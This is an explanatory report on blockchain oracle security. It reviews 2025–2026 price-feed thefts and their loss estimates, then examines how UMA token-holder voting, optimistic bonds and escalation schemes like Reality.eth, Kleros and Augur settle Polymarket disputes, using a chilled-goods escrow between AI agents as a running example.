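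These versions are compatible, but the difference matters for preventing a repeat. Keeping the key in a chip that never releases it would have helped if the intruder copied the key, but an intruder could have got the signing system to sign a false price without the key ever leaving the chip.

Estimates of the loss vary too. On the day of the attack, *The Ostium Exploit* (Sawinyh, 2026) reported about 11.86 million dollars, the largest single withdrawal. Halborn estimated 18 million. Ostium reported 23.75 million, as did SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026). Traders' deposits were safe in separate contracts, so the loss fell on the people who had supplied the pool.

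Ostium's monitoring detected the activity and blocked further withdrawals. The company then moved to a new production environment with updated security controls, and trading resumed on 23 July. At the end of the month, it was still preparing a plan to compensate the pool's suppliers. Halborn points out that Ostium's bug bounty, which pays researchers for reporting flaws, did not cover the systems the attacker reached, so fewer outsiders had reason to examine them.

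Good data could not prevent this, because anyone who can sign in the reporter's name can ignore the reporter's sources. Sawinyh says Ostium's prices came from Chainlink's Data Streams and Stork Network, and in May the exchange had announced a partnership with Nasdaq for share prices.

A second signer would have helped Ostium if it was separate from the first. After a 2026 attack on the KelpDAO bridge, the security firm OpenZeppelin argued that requiring two independent verifiers to agree would have made that attack ineffective. For Ostium, the two signers would also have to avoid sharing a cloud account, an administrator or a supplier, because a single compromise could otherwise expose both keys.

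Tydro, the largest lending protocol on the Ink network, halted its markets in May 2026 after Chaos Labs, a risk-management company, warned it on 4 May of an attack on its oracle provider. Chaos Labs said the attack resembled the work of a "nation-state attacker". Tydro said that no false prices had reached its markets, according to yyctrader's *Tydro Keeps Markets Paused After Chaos Labs Flags Suspected Nation-State Attack*. It decided to keep them closed until it had moved to Chainlink's feeds. The precaution seems reasonable, but it let the attacker halt Tydro's markets without submitting a false price.

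### Limits on a false price

Hydration's safeguard, the Withdrawal Limiter, could work without anyone knowing which link had failed. It held back part of what the attacker tried to take, and Hydration used that money to repay the fraudulent loans. Antipov puts the repayment at about $4.91 million, more than twice what the attacker got out. EconoTimes reports that the repayment restored lenders' access to their money and returned interest rates to normal.

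Galaxy Research had argued against such limits in July, after the Ostium theft. An application that can delay withdrawals can also delay honest users, and regulators may then require it to freeze accounts. People who cannot withdraw may also trade claims on their delayed money, which gives attackers something new to exploit. Galaxy Research would rather focus on protecting keys, verifiers and administrators.

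These objections have some force for an open market where users expect to withdraw whenever they like, but much less for an escrow, where the money is already locked and both sides can agree on a delay before they sign. In the chilled-goods deal, a day between the report and the payment would cost the carrier a day's interest on 10,000 dollars. The delay only helps if somebody is watching and can stop the payment. At Bonzo, the false price stood for 45 minutes before a correct update replaced it, and the team paused lending five minutes after that. A one-hour delay on unusually large loans would have lasted until after the pause.

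Many of the thefts also depended on obviously false prices, such as SAUCE at a trillion times its value, SPY at $2 billion and bitcoin at $5,000. Such prices are easy to reject by comparing them with the previous price. A deviation limit set at a hundredfold change would hardly ever discard a correct price, and it would have caught the false prices for SAUCE, SPY and NSTR. It would have missed those at bZx, Mango and Ostium, which were within a factor of about fifteen of the true price.

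An escrow between AI agents usually can't use this defence, because a false report can look normal. A reading of 7.6 degrees looks normal even if the container reached 9.1, and so does "delivered" even if the truck never came. The price-feed thefts needed large errors because the attackers wanted to borrow millions against very little collateral, but someone who wants to win one shipment dispute needs an error of less than two degrees.

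### Counting the losses

The best-known estimate of losses, which Duley and colleagues cite, is 403.2 million dollars from 41 attacks in 2022. Chainalysis, a company that traces payments on blockchains, published the estimate in March 2023, and later papers have repeated it. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, for example, cites losses of over 400 million dollars to show how much is at risk when an oracle fails.

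Chainalysis was mainly describing attackers who use large trades to drive up the price of thinly traded tokens, so its total mostly reflects market manipulation and is of little use for estimating losses from forged signatures or stolen keys. The Mango Markets attack alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total if the full amount taken is counted, even though Eisenberg returned more than half of it. Chainalysis put all crypto thefts that year at about 3.8 billion dollars, so oracle manipulation made up roughly a tenth.

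Totals for 2026 tend to cover hacks of every kind. According to The Block, the security company Immunefi counted about 972 million dollars in losses across a record 207 incidents in the first half of the year. That total includes losses from stolen keys, faulty bridges and many other causes unrelated to prices. The YieldBlox theft and Moonwell's February loss together account for little more than 1% of it.

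Adding up individual cases gives a minimum for oracle losses in 2026, but the result depends on what counts as a loss.

| Incident | Lower figure (million dollars) | Higher figure (million dollars) | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostium | 18 | 23.75 | Halborn's estimate and the company's own count |
| YieldBlox | 10.8 | 10.97 | Separate estimates by Bankless and Rekt |
| Bonzo Lend | 9.05 | 10.06 | The higher figure includes the borrower who promised to return the money |
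| Nostra | 1.93 | 3.5 | The lower figure covers only money moved to Ethereum soon after the attack |
| Hydration | 2.23 | 7.14 | The higher figure adds the loans repaid with money the limiter had caught |

Losses from these incidents total between about 52 and 66 million dollars, including 10.48 million from Moonwell's two losses in 2026. That is well below the figure for 2022, but it does not prove that oracles have become safer, because this total covers only seven prominent cases, whereas Chainalysis tried to count every case it could identify. One more theft the size of Mango's would triple the total. There is even less evidence for 2025, and Moonwell's loss of 3.7 million dollars that November is far too little to represent the whole year.

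Lists of hacks also miss losses that nobody reports as theft. In the Dai liquidations on Compound, borrowers lost deposits, but no hacker took a pool of money. The bettors who seem to have moved bitcoin's price to win Polymarket's five-minute bets took their winnings from other customers through ordinary trades, and the platform's contracts paid out as designed. Losses from a false temperature reading in a private shipping deal would be even harder to count, because only the people who lost money would be likely to notice.

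## Voting by people who have money at stake

A price feed can't show whether a truck arrived on time or whether two governments signed a treaty. Some oracles settle such questions by a vote, open to anyone who first locks up money. Voters are promised a reward for correct answers, but a smart contract can only compare the votes with each other, so it rewards voting with the majority.

### Why strangers might tell the truth

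In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York City if they could not communicate beforehand. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. Other places would have worked just as well, but the station stands out, and each person can expect the other to think of it. Economists call such an answer a Schelling point.

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, proposed an oracle of this kind in *SchellingCoin* (2014). Participants would each report the price of ether in dollars without seeing the other reports, and everyone whose number fell in the middle half of the sorted list would earn a reward. A group could defeat the scheme by agreeing on a false price, but Buterin assumed that strangers would find that hard. Because there are many possible false prices and only one true one, a participant who wants to match the others does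 best to report the market price.

Truthcoin, another proposal from 2014, settled bets by a vote of token holders and took tokens from those who voted wrongly, a penalty called slashing. The prediction market Augur closely followed it a year later, according to *SoK*, a survey of decentralised prediction markets by Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025).

*Astraea* (Adler, Berryhill and colleagues, 2018) splits the work between voters and certifiers. Voters risk little and earn little, and they can't choose which question they get, so nobody can easily aim votes at one particular answer. Certifiers choose their questions and stake much more. They earn a reward if their verdict matches the voters' and lose money if it doesn't. The paper shows that under certain conditions this game has an honest Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by voting dishonestly if everyone else votes honestly.

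A voter who guesses instead of checking the evidence saves time and still gets paid if the guess matches the majority. *Blockchain Oracle Design Patterns* (2021) describes a successor called Shintaku that is meant to address this problem, and another design that uses paired questions so that people who hold a minority view can still earn a reward for stating it.

Few people use the more elaborate schemes. Rahman and colleagues note that designs with formal guarantees are complex to run and can fail if one person votes under many names or if all voters rely on the same source. UMA (Universal Market Access) uses a simpler vote, and Polymarket has sent its disputes to UMA since 2022.

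### One vote, from stake to penalty

In April 2026 Garrick Wilhelm, a Canadian new to Polymarket, bet 567 dollars that Israel and Hezbollah would not reach a ceasefire. Israel then agreed to a truce with the Lebanese government. Some traders argued that this counted as a deal with Hezbollah, but Wilhelm read the rules differently. *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes* (Osipovich and Kessler, 2026) describes how he learned that UMA's token holders would settle the dispute.

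A Polymarket question goes to a vote of token holders only after two challenges to a proposed answer. Holders must have locked up, or staked, their tokens to vote, and each staked token counts as one vote. Anyone can buy tokens, and most voters are anonymous.

Voting has two phases. In the first, each voter submits a hash of the chosen answer combined with a secret random number. The random number hides the answer, since anyone could otherwise compute the hashes of "Yes" and "No" and see which one matched. In the second phase, voters publish their answers and random numbers, and the contract checks them against the hashes. Nobody can copy another vote from the ledger during the first phase or change a vote in the second.

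Rahman and colleagues report that an answer passes with 65% support, and that voting goes to another round if no answer reaches that level. The process takes 48 to 96 hours, during which people can still trade on the question. Voters on the losing side then forfeit part of their stake to those who won. Holders who miss a vote also pay a penalty in proportion to their stake.

The secrecy protects only voters who keep quiet, and UMA's voters argue about each case on Discord, a chat service, where they may announce their votes. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026), an investigation for Barron's, describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump said he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On 29 March a voter with roughly 10% of the votes announced a "Yes" on Discord, and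 the odds of "Yes" climbed as high as 96.5% without any new reports of a conversation. Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched, and the market settled on "No".

These voters coordinated twice in a few days, first around a large holder and then around the company, contrary to Buterin's premise that voters could not coordinate.

### What the payoffs reward

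Suppose the true answer is "No", and a voter gains 10 dollars for voting with the majority and loses 10 dollars for voting against it.

| | Most others vote No | Most others vote Yes |
|---|---|---|
| Vote No (true) | +10 | −10 |
| Vote Yes (false) | −10 | +10 |

Let p be the chance that most others vote "No". An honest vote then earns an average of 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 dollars, and a false vote earns 10 − 20p, so honesty is profitable only if p is above one half. A voter who is 90% sure that most others will report the truth expects to gain 8 dollars by voting honestly and lose 8 by lying. At 40%, the voter expects to lose 2 dollars by voting honestly and gain 2 by lying.

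The true outcome affects a voter's payoff only through p. Proving that an honest equilibrium exists doesn't rule out a dishonest one. If everyone expects "Yes", voting "Yes" is a Nash equilibrium even when the true answer is "No", because anyone who switches alone to "No" loses 10 dollars.

For most questions p is probably close to one. If a football match ended 2–0, no voter has reason to expect the others to report a draw. More than half of the challenges that Liu and colleagues studied concerned answers proposed before the question was due, and voters can easily agree that such an answer came too early.

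Unclear wording makes p much harder to judge. In 2025 Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, which some people called a suit and others did not. Trading on the question exceeded 200 million dollars, according to *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026). UMA's voters decided on "No". A voter here has to predict which definition the others will choose, and finding out what the largest holders think may help more than examining what Zelenskyy wore.

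Checking the facts also takes time, which the payoff table leaves out. UMA's penalty for a missed vote depends on the voter's stake and not on the difficulty of the question, so Liu and colleagues warn that it may be too small to justify the work of investigating a hard case.

The chilled-goods escrow would be a hard case. Voters would see a signed log with a highest reading of 7.6 degrees and a complaint from the buyer that the pallets were warm. Even a voter who believed the buyer would expect most others to vote according to the log, because everyone can see it. The vote would then repeat the logger's reading, even if the reading was wrong.

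### A promise that may cost nothing

Buterin published the main theoretical objection himself in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), crediting the computer scientist Andrew Miller with the idea. An outsider promises to compensate people who vote for a false answer, but only if that answer loses. Those voters no longer fear being in the minority. Everyone knows that the others have heard the same promise, so everyone expects more false votes. If they expect enough of them, the false answer wins and the outsider owes nothing.

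The promise works only if voters believe it, so the outsider must show enough money to pay them all, and must pay if the truth wins. Voters can also organise against it, but that requires them to coordinate, which the scheme assumes they can't do.

In a second essay in 2015, Buterin proposed letting the system split in two after a serious dispute. Each version would penalise the other side's voters, and users would choose which version to keep. A bribed voter might then hold tokens in a version that nobody wants. Augur adopted a form of this proposal.

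Secret ballots would also help, because an outsider who can't see how people voted doesn't know whom to pay. UMA's ballots are secret only until the second phase, when they become public. Rahman and colleagues also favour drawing voters at random and calling larger panels on appeal, which makes it harder to know in advance whom to influence.

UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, argues that the token's value discourages manipulation. He told DL News in 2025 that holders want it to rise, and that in a manipulated system it "becomes worthless". This gives large holders a reason for restraint, but a weaker one than before, because the token had fallen 98% from its 2021 peak by May 2026. Liu and colleagues object that the loss is unrelated to what someone can gain from a particular market and does not compensate the people who were cheated. A holder with 5% of the tokens also bears only 5% of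 any fall in their total value. Rahman and colleagues add that if successful attacks push the price down, the next attack becomes cheaper.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 Polymarket users were betting on whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed mineral deal before April. Between 24 and 25 March the odds of "Yes" rose from 9% to 100%, according to The Block's *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet’s resolution* (2025). There was no agreement yet. Someone had proposed "Yes" too early, others challenged the proposal, and UMA's voters upheld "Yes". The two governments signed a deal on 30 April, a month after the deadline.

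The 7 million dollars usually cited for the Ukraine market is its trading volume, although *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*, an entry in White's chronicle Web3 Is Going Just Great, describes it as money spent. Volume counts every trade, so a claim that pays one dollar adds 5 dollars to the volume if it changes hands ten times at 50 cents, but nobody can lose more than a dollar on it. The biggest loser in the market lost about 73,000 dollars and the biggest winner made just over 55,000, according to CoinDesk's *A Contentious Ukraine Bet Leads to Clash Between Polymarket, UMA Communities* (2025).

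CoinDesk called the vote an attack and traced it to a wallet named BornTooLate.eth, which held about 1.3 million UMA tokens. ForkLog repeated a journalist's claim that one large holder had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts. That would put the total at about 20 million, of which 1.3 million is only 6.5%. Both reports could be correct if BornTooLate.eth was one of the three accounts.

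Many people took this for deliberate capture, because one holder had enough votes to influence the result and voted for an answer that was false on the public evidence. But buying the tokens just to profit from this market would have been a poor plan. CoinDesk estimated that the wallet's tokens would have cost more than 2 million dollars, many times the largest winnings. The owner still had the tokens afterwards, but had begun buying them more than a year earlier, which doesn't suggest a plan to win this bet. Winnings spread over several accounts would be harder to spot, however.

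UMA's supporters denied that it was an attack and said the oracle had worked as intended. A more charitable reading of the vote is that Polymarket's clarification that it was too early to settle the market came too late. By then voters may have expected "Yes" to win, and switching would have risked a penalty. Late clarifications seem to be unusual, since 83% of the clarifications in Nechepurenko's data came after the technical request to the oracle but before anyone had proposed an answer. The Trump–Xi vote suggests that UMA's voters will follow a clarification that arrives while they can still change their minds. But this reading depends on when voters in the Ukraine case saw the clarification, which the reports above don't include.

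Neither explanation seems complete, because a quarter of the votes is far short of the 65% threshold. Other people must have supplied most of the "Yes" votes. Some may have misread the question. Others may have known the answer but followed the large holder to avoid being slashed. That was a sensible choice under the rules, and it is the danger Rahman and colleagues use this case to illustrate.

Polymarket admitted that the market had settled against its users' expectations and its own clarification, but refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure". In 2024, by contrast, it had declared UMA wrong and refunded traders after UMA's voters found that Barron Trump had not been involved in launching a digital token. UMA offers no appeal on the facts, because in its system the winning vote defines the correct answer.

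### Who holds the votes, and who has bet

UMA's votes become public, so reporters and researchers can count them. Rahman and colleagues found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes and that the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass an answer on their own.

In May 2026, the Wall Street Journal linked at least 60% of UMA's active voters to Polymarket accounts and found that the ten largest wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes (Chepkova, 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had money on the result. *Strange Judges*, a newsletter article, puts the number of these disputes at more than 300 over the past year, so the Journal must have examined roughly 1,500 disputes in total.

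Secondary reports are imprecise about another of the Journal's figures. Chepkova writes that more than 1,150 markets had triggered arbitration by mid-May 2026, but Osipovich and Kessler's article refers to bets that had triggered disputes, and a first dispute does not yet lead to a vote.

Devor's investigation for Barron's found conflicts far more often than the Journal did. In a random sample of 50 votes from a four-month period, 36 included voters with active bets on the question. The sample is small, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the difference between one in five and nearly three in four. The Journal looked at a whole year, so conflicts may have become more common over time. The two newsrooms may also have used different rules for linking a voting wallet to a betting account.

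In all 36 cases, the voters with bets voted for the side they had backed. This is weak evidence of bias, because people generally bet on what they believe, so honest voters would produce much the same pattern. A voter who changed sides after buying the opposite claim would be a stronger sign.

Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes* reports Bloomberg's finding that nine wallets cast roughly half of all the tokens voted on Polymarket questions over three years. DeFi Rate quotes a further Bloomberg finding, that the nine "have essentially always voted together and for the winning position". They may be working as a bloc. But if more than half the cases are premature, nine careful voters acting independently would also agree most of the time, and wallets with half the votes will rarely lose when they agree.

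| Analysis | Sample | Concentration | Disputes with a voter who had bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | One snapshot of UMA wallets | Top five: 45.6% | Not given |
| Wall Street Journal, in Chepkova | About a year of disputes | Top ten: over half in most disputes | About 20% |
| Barron's, by Devor | 50 random votes from four months | Not given | 72% |
| Bloomberg, in Outlook Money | Three years of votes | Top nine: about half | Not given |

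The three measures of concentration give fairly similar results, but they all count wallets, not people. Control may be more concentrated than measured, because one person can own several wallets, or less concentrated, because one wallet may vote on behalf of many holders.

None of these analyses tested whether the voters were right. Wen and colleagues offer a partial check. They asked AI models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before UMA's decision, and the best model agreed with UMA on 232. The voters are therefore unlikely to be routinely ruling against the evidence. In the other 27 cases, either the model or UMA may have been wrong, and where they agreed, both may have relied on the same mistaken reports.

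### The defence of interested voters

Polymarket told Barron's that only 0.21% of its markets had led to a UMA vote in the past year. The share measured in money is probably larger, because people dispute the markets they care about. Bloomberg counted 230 contracts settled by UMA votes in April 2026, with more than a billion dollars in trading volume.

The company also argued that slashing gives voters strong reasons not to vote against a verifiable outcome, "regardless of any external position". This claim is too broad. Suppose a false vote would cost someone 200 dollars in penalties and lost rewards, and a false result would win them a 5,000-dollar bet. If the vote has one chance in a thousand of deciding the result, it adds only 5 dollars to their expected winnings, so slashing deters the false vote. If it has one chance in ten, it adds 500 dollars, which is more than the false vote would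 cost. A holder large enough to make the false answer win isn't slashed, because the penalty falls on the minority.

Lambur told Barron's that the votes it had identified "didn't shift the overall vote outcome at all". If so, the conflicts in Barron's sample did no direct harm. But votes can also matter by changing what others expect. In the Trump–Xi case, the Discord announcement changed expectations before the result went the other way.

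A voter known as Scout gave a blunter defence. UMA.rocks, a group of UMA voters, had removed Scout after allegations of market manipulation. Scout admitted to regularly voting on markets while holding bets in them, but told the Journal that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". The argument has some merit, because traders have a reason to read the rules and follow the news, while a neutral token holder might just copy the majority. An earlier analysis by DL News found that prominent members of one trading chat had won thousands of dollars on disputed markets and rarely lost on them, which could reflect either better research or influence over the votes.

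There are alternatives to Scout's choice. Kalshi pays its own staff to decide, and Polymarket's newer American platform doesn't use UMA either. A system could also let traders present evidence but not vote on markets they have bet on, though anonymous voters could evade this rule with a second wallet. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the current process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Vigna (2026) reports in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* that a July 2026 lawsuit alleged the process is open to manipulation.

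The argument that voters will be well informed is weaker for a private delivery, because the few people who know how warm the pallets got mostly work for one party or the other. Excluding them means strangers decide by reading the carrier's log, but if they can vote, the party that can afford more tokens gets more votes.

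## Challenging a report and escalating the dispute

A vote takes days and occupies hundreds of people, but most answers that reach an oracle are not in doubt. An optimistic oracle avoids unnecessary votes by accepting a claim unchecked if the claimant has posted a bond and nobody objects in time. UMA, whose token holders settle Polymarket's disputes, works this way.

### From a claim to a payment

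Suppose the buyer and the carrier of the chilled goods use an optimistic oracle instead of the freight inspector, and adopt Polymarket's terms. According to Polymarket's documentation, these are a bond of typically $750 and a two-hour challenge window.

The truck arrives at 2 p.m. on Friday. At 3 p.m. the carrier's agent claims that the load came on time and never exceeded 8 degrees, and posts a 750-dollar bond. If nobody objects by 5 p.m., the claim stands, the carrier gets its bond back, and the escrow pays out the 10,000 dollars.

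The buyer's staff open the container and find warm pallets, so at 4:30 the buyer's agent challenges the claim with a bond of its own. The contract discards the request and opens a new one instead of sending the payment to a vote, as 0xkowloon explains in *Market Resolution*. At 5 p.m. the carrier makes the same claim again, with a second bond. The buyer must now challenge again and post another 750 dollars, because an unchallenged second claim would release the money at 7 p.m. In the newest contracts, voters still rule on the first disputed claim, but that ruling closes only the abandoned round and has no effect on the market, according to OpenZeppelin (2026), which audited them. Because of the reset, one mistaken objector can delay a payment by a few hours but must post two bonds to force a vote.

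After the second challenge, both sides have a day or two to present evidence before the vote. Polymarket allows four to six days for the whole dispute. In Nechepurenko's data, the median time from a second-round challenge to settlement was 2.8 to 3.7 days, depending on the contract version. The carrier would therefore wait until the middle of the following week.

Voters can answer "Yes", "No", "Unknown" or "Too early". "Unknown" splits the money equally, so the buyer and the carrier could each get 5,000 dollars. An ERC-8183 evaluator cannot order such a split. "Too early" reopens the question.

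Once nobody can challenge the answer, someone still has to trigger settlement. On Polymarket, this took a median of one and a half to ten minutes for undisputed claims. In the general version of the design in the developer documentation of Sui, a blockchain project, the loser's bond goes to the winner. A buyer who wins would recover the 10,000 dollars and its own 1,500 in bonds, plus up to 1,500 of the carrier's. A buyer who loses would lose 11,500 dollars and keep the warm food.

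### Who will object

The process works only if "someone is available to dispute any incorrect proposals", as PolymarketGuide's *The Market Resolution Process* puts it. On 5 July 2025 the Houston Astros beat the Los Angeles Dodgers 18–1 at baseball, but Polymarket's market on the game settled in favour of the Dodgers. Every major sports outlet had the right score, yet nobody stopped the false answer in time. Traders lost more than 217,000 dollars, according to PolymarketGuide's *Astros vs. Dodgers*. Since a false report can settle a market even when the score is public, the lack of a dispute is weak evidence for a report about a container that only five people have seen.

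Somebody who is watching must also find the challenge worth its cost. A stranger to the deal can only win or lose bonds, and so needs better than even odds, as Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated for Recourse. The buyer also stands to recover the price. If the buyer's bonds total T, the price is V, and the buyer's chance of winning is q, a challenge gains V + T with chance q and loses T otherwise. It pays when

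q > T / (V + 2T).

For bonds of 1,500 dollars and a price of 10,000 dollars, the threshold is 11.5%. A buyer with one chance in eight of persuading the voters is therefore better off challenging, even if the goods arrived cold. To deter a buyer with one chance in four, the bonds would have to total 5,000 dollars, half the price of the job. On a 100-dollar job with the same 1,500 dollars in bonds, the threshold is 48%, and an honest buyer may not be able to afford the bonds. A fixed bond therefore doesn't suit both large and small agreements.

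The challenger must also be able to win the dispute, and being right about the event isn't always enough. In July 2025 a Polymarket trader posted answers for all 40 drivers in a NASCAR race one minute after the finish, with a bond of 750 dollars on each. Other users challenged every answer because he had not waited for the post-race inspection, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*. The inspection confirmed the winner he had named, but his answers still failed because he had posted them too early. The two sides put up about 60,000 dollars in bonds over a market where people had bet about 10,000.

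Some challengers look for such mistakes, and a few provoke them. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) describes newcomers who lose their bonds to the same people who encouraged them to propose wrong answers.

### Bidding, juries and splitting the token

Oracles differ most in how they handle a dispute that neither side will concede. On Reality.eth, an oracle on Ethereum, anyone can replace the current answer by posting at least twice the previous bond. Each new answer restarts a waiting period, and if the period ends without another answer, the last one is final. If the carrier posts 100 dollars on a false "Yes", the buyer must post at least 200 dollars to change the answer to "No". The carrier would then need at least 400 dollars to change it back, and the buyer at least 800 to reply again.

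| Round | Answer | New bond (dollars) | That party's total so far (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrier: Yes | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | Buyer: No | 200 | 200 |
| 3 | Carrier: Yes | 400 | 500 |
| 4 | Buyer: No | 800 | 1,000 |
| 5 | Carrier: Yes | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 6 | Buyer: No | 3,200 | 4,200 |
| 7 | Carrier: Yes | 6,400 | 8,500 |
| 8 | Buyer: No | 12,800 | 17,000 |

If the buyer stops after round 7, it loses $4,200 in bonds as well as the $10,000 in escrow. To continue, it must find $12,800, which is more than the shipment is worth. Whoever stops forfeits everything posted so far, so both sides have a reason to continue. The carrier can win by having more cash.

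The defence is that anyone may join the dispute. By round 7 the carrier has 8,500 dollars on a false answer, and a stranger who posts the next "No" can collect part of it. The reward for correcting the lie grows as the liar bids more. But the stranger has to know the truth and expect not to be outbid. Doubling the bond each round at least keeps disputes short. With a one-day clock and a first bond of 100 dollars, the twentieth bond is over 52 million dollars, so very few disputes could last three weeks.

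The person who asks the question can also name an arbitrator. Anyone can then pay the arbitrator's fee to end the bidding and get a ruling. How well this protects a party with little money depends on how well the arbitrator judges.

Kleros, which some Reality.eth questions use as arbitrator, escalates a dispute by enlarging the jury. It draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token, and larger stakes improve the odds of being drawn. The first jury usually has three members. Each appeal doubles the number and adds one, so the next juries have seven and fifteen. Jurors who vote against the final ruling lose part of their stake.

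If an adversary holds 30% of the stake and all other jurors vote honestly, the adversary has a 22% chance of a majority on a jury of three, 13% on a jury of seven and 5% on a jury of fifteen. An honest party who loses the first round by bad luck can therefore appeal with some confidence. But if the adversary holds 60%, its chances rise with each appeal, from 65% to 71% to 79%. Similarly, if most of the pool would wrongly but honestly trust the carrier's log, a larger jury makes that verdict more certain. Each appeal also costs more because there are more jurors to pay.

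Augur, the prediction market that adopted Buterin's idea of splitting after a serious dispute, has no final judge. People who reject an answer stake tokens on another one, and the stake they need roughly doubles in the later rounds. In Augur's second version, once the stake on a single challenge reaches 2.5% of all tokens, the token splits into a separate token for each possible answer. Holders have 60 days to move their tokens to the answer they believe is true, and other open markets wait until they have done so.

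Nobody would split a whole oracle over one truck. The possibility of a split is meant to end smaller disputes earlier, because a liar can foresee being left with tokens that nobody wants.

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019), by Williams and Augur co-founder Peterson, analyses a family of mechanisms built on that idea. Williams and Peterson reject schemes that pay voters for matching the majority, because voters on a public blockchain can sign binding deals to lie together.

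In their simplest design, a customer pays a fee to everyone who holds a token in the reporting pool, then asks the question. The answer with the most tokens behind it wins. The next customer then removes from the pool every token whose owner did not report the truth. A removed token earns no more fees, so its price falls. Liars can win the vote and still lose money because the next customer, not the majority, judges each answer.

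In a hypothetical pool of a million tokens, each token is worth 10 dollars inside the pool and 1 dollar outside it. If everyone votes on a yes-or-no question, a false answer needs just over 500,000 tokens to win, and the owners of those tokens lose about 4.5 million dollars. Williams and Peterson compare this loss with everything the reporters could gain from the false answer, including from bets placed elsewhere. They prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium under a condition of this kind, where the loss must exceed the gain, and that under further conditions this remains true even when customers and reporters collude.

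The proof assumes that everyone is rational and risk-neutral, never runs short of money, and can use a blockchain that nobody can censor. Its most restrictive assumption is that an answer counts as true only if it is common knowledge, which informally means that any user with web access could quickly verify it. Otherwise, the correct answer is "Invalid". The proof therefore covers the baseball game, but for the temperature of the buyer's pallets the mechanism should answer "Invalid", and the contract would need a separate rule for who then gets the money.

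### How often people object on Polymarket

Several dispute rates for Polymarket are in circulation, and they measure different things.

| Figure | What it counts | Out of what | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0% (Nechepurenko) | 1,604 disputes | 159,447 proposed answers | To 30 November 2025 |
| 0.26% (Nechepurenko) | 144 disputes | 55,132 answers proposed through the newest contract he studied | August to November 2025 |
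| About 1.3% (UMA) | Disputes | Not stated, but for UMA's whole oracle and not only Polymarket | August 2025 |
| 0.21% (Polymarket, to Barron's) | Markets that led to a vote | All markets | A year, reported in 2026 |
| More than 1,150 (The Defiant) | Disputed markets | No denominator | January to early June 2026 |

The first and third rates agree fairly well. The rate for votes is lower because most disputes end at the reset. Of the 1,604 disputes, only 253 concerned a replacement request, the stage from which a question can go to a vote. The last figure comes from The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026), which reports that it had already passed the 2025 total. Polymarket has grown quickly, so the count could rise that fast even if the rate stayed the same.

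These numbers all count objections, so they miss cases like the Astros market, which settled on a false answer without a challenge. Measures of accuracy can miss such cases too. Nechepurenko found that the first answer matched the settled one in more than 99.7% of settled requests from September to November 2025, but a false answer that nobody challenges also counts as a match. He warns against reading the figure as a general accuracy score.

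The rules can also change while people are trading. Polymarket submits its question to the oracle when it creates a market, often days or weeks before anyone can answer. Nechepurenko counted 1,549 official clarifications, affecting 1,350 of 185,550 questions. He matched clarifications to requests, and because a question can have several requests, this produced 1,711 pairs. In 1,426 pairs (83%), the clarification came between the request and the first proposed answer. In 227 (about 13%), somebody had already proposed an answer at least once, and in the remaining 58, the clarification came before the first request. Clarifications are therefore rare, but nearly all of them reach people who may already have bet on the old wording.

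### When the wording decides the money

The 2025 market on Zelenskyy's suit shows that challenging a report does little to resolve a vague term. The first answer was "Yes", but the market settled on "No" after nine days and several disputes, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. That outcome was consistent with UMA's ruling in May that a similar outfit was not a suit. More than 57% of the trading took place in the last six days, when the market should already have settled and people were betting mainly on how the voters would interpret the word "suit".

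In the second case, the disputed term was a date. Polymarket asked whether MicroStrategy, now called Strategy and known for its large bitcoin holdings, would sell any bitcoin by 31 May 2026. The company sold 32 bitcoin for about 2.5 million dollars between 26 and 31 May and disclosed the sale in a regulatory filing on 1 June. Two proposed answers of "No" were challenged, and the question went to a vote.

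One side argued that the company had sold before the deadline, which was what the question asked, while the other argued that nobody could have confirmed the sale by then. Polymarket took the second view in a notice to voters: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's timeframe does not qualify." DeFi Rate reports that the notice came late and that one trader, who said he had lost $500,000, accused the platform of rewriting the conditions after the filing. The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* reports that 98.6% of the voting power went to "No".

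The near-unanimous vote is weak evidence that "No" was the better reading, because the platform had told voters how to read the rule and UMA penalises voters in the minority. The "Yes" side had the better case on the question's plain wording, since "sells by" refers to when the sale happens, not when it is reported. Requiring confirmation by the deadline can also be sensible, because it lets a market close on time, but traders needed to know about that requirement before they bet.

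Reports also differ on how much was traded. The Defiant puts it at more than 60 million dollars, and DeFi Rate at 175.2 million. The larger figure may include the companion markets with deadlines of 30 June and 31 December, which both settled on "Yes" without a dispute.

Two weeks later, a still larger market was stuck on the word "permanent". The contract required a permanent end to hostilities, but the United States and Iran had announced an interim agreement to reopen the Strait of Hormuz, as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck*.

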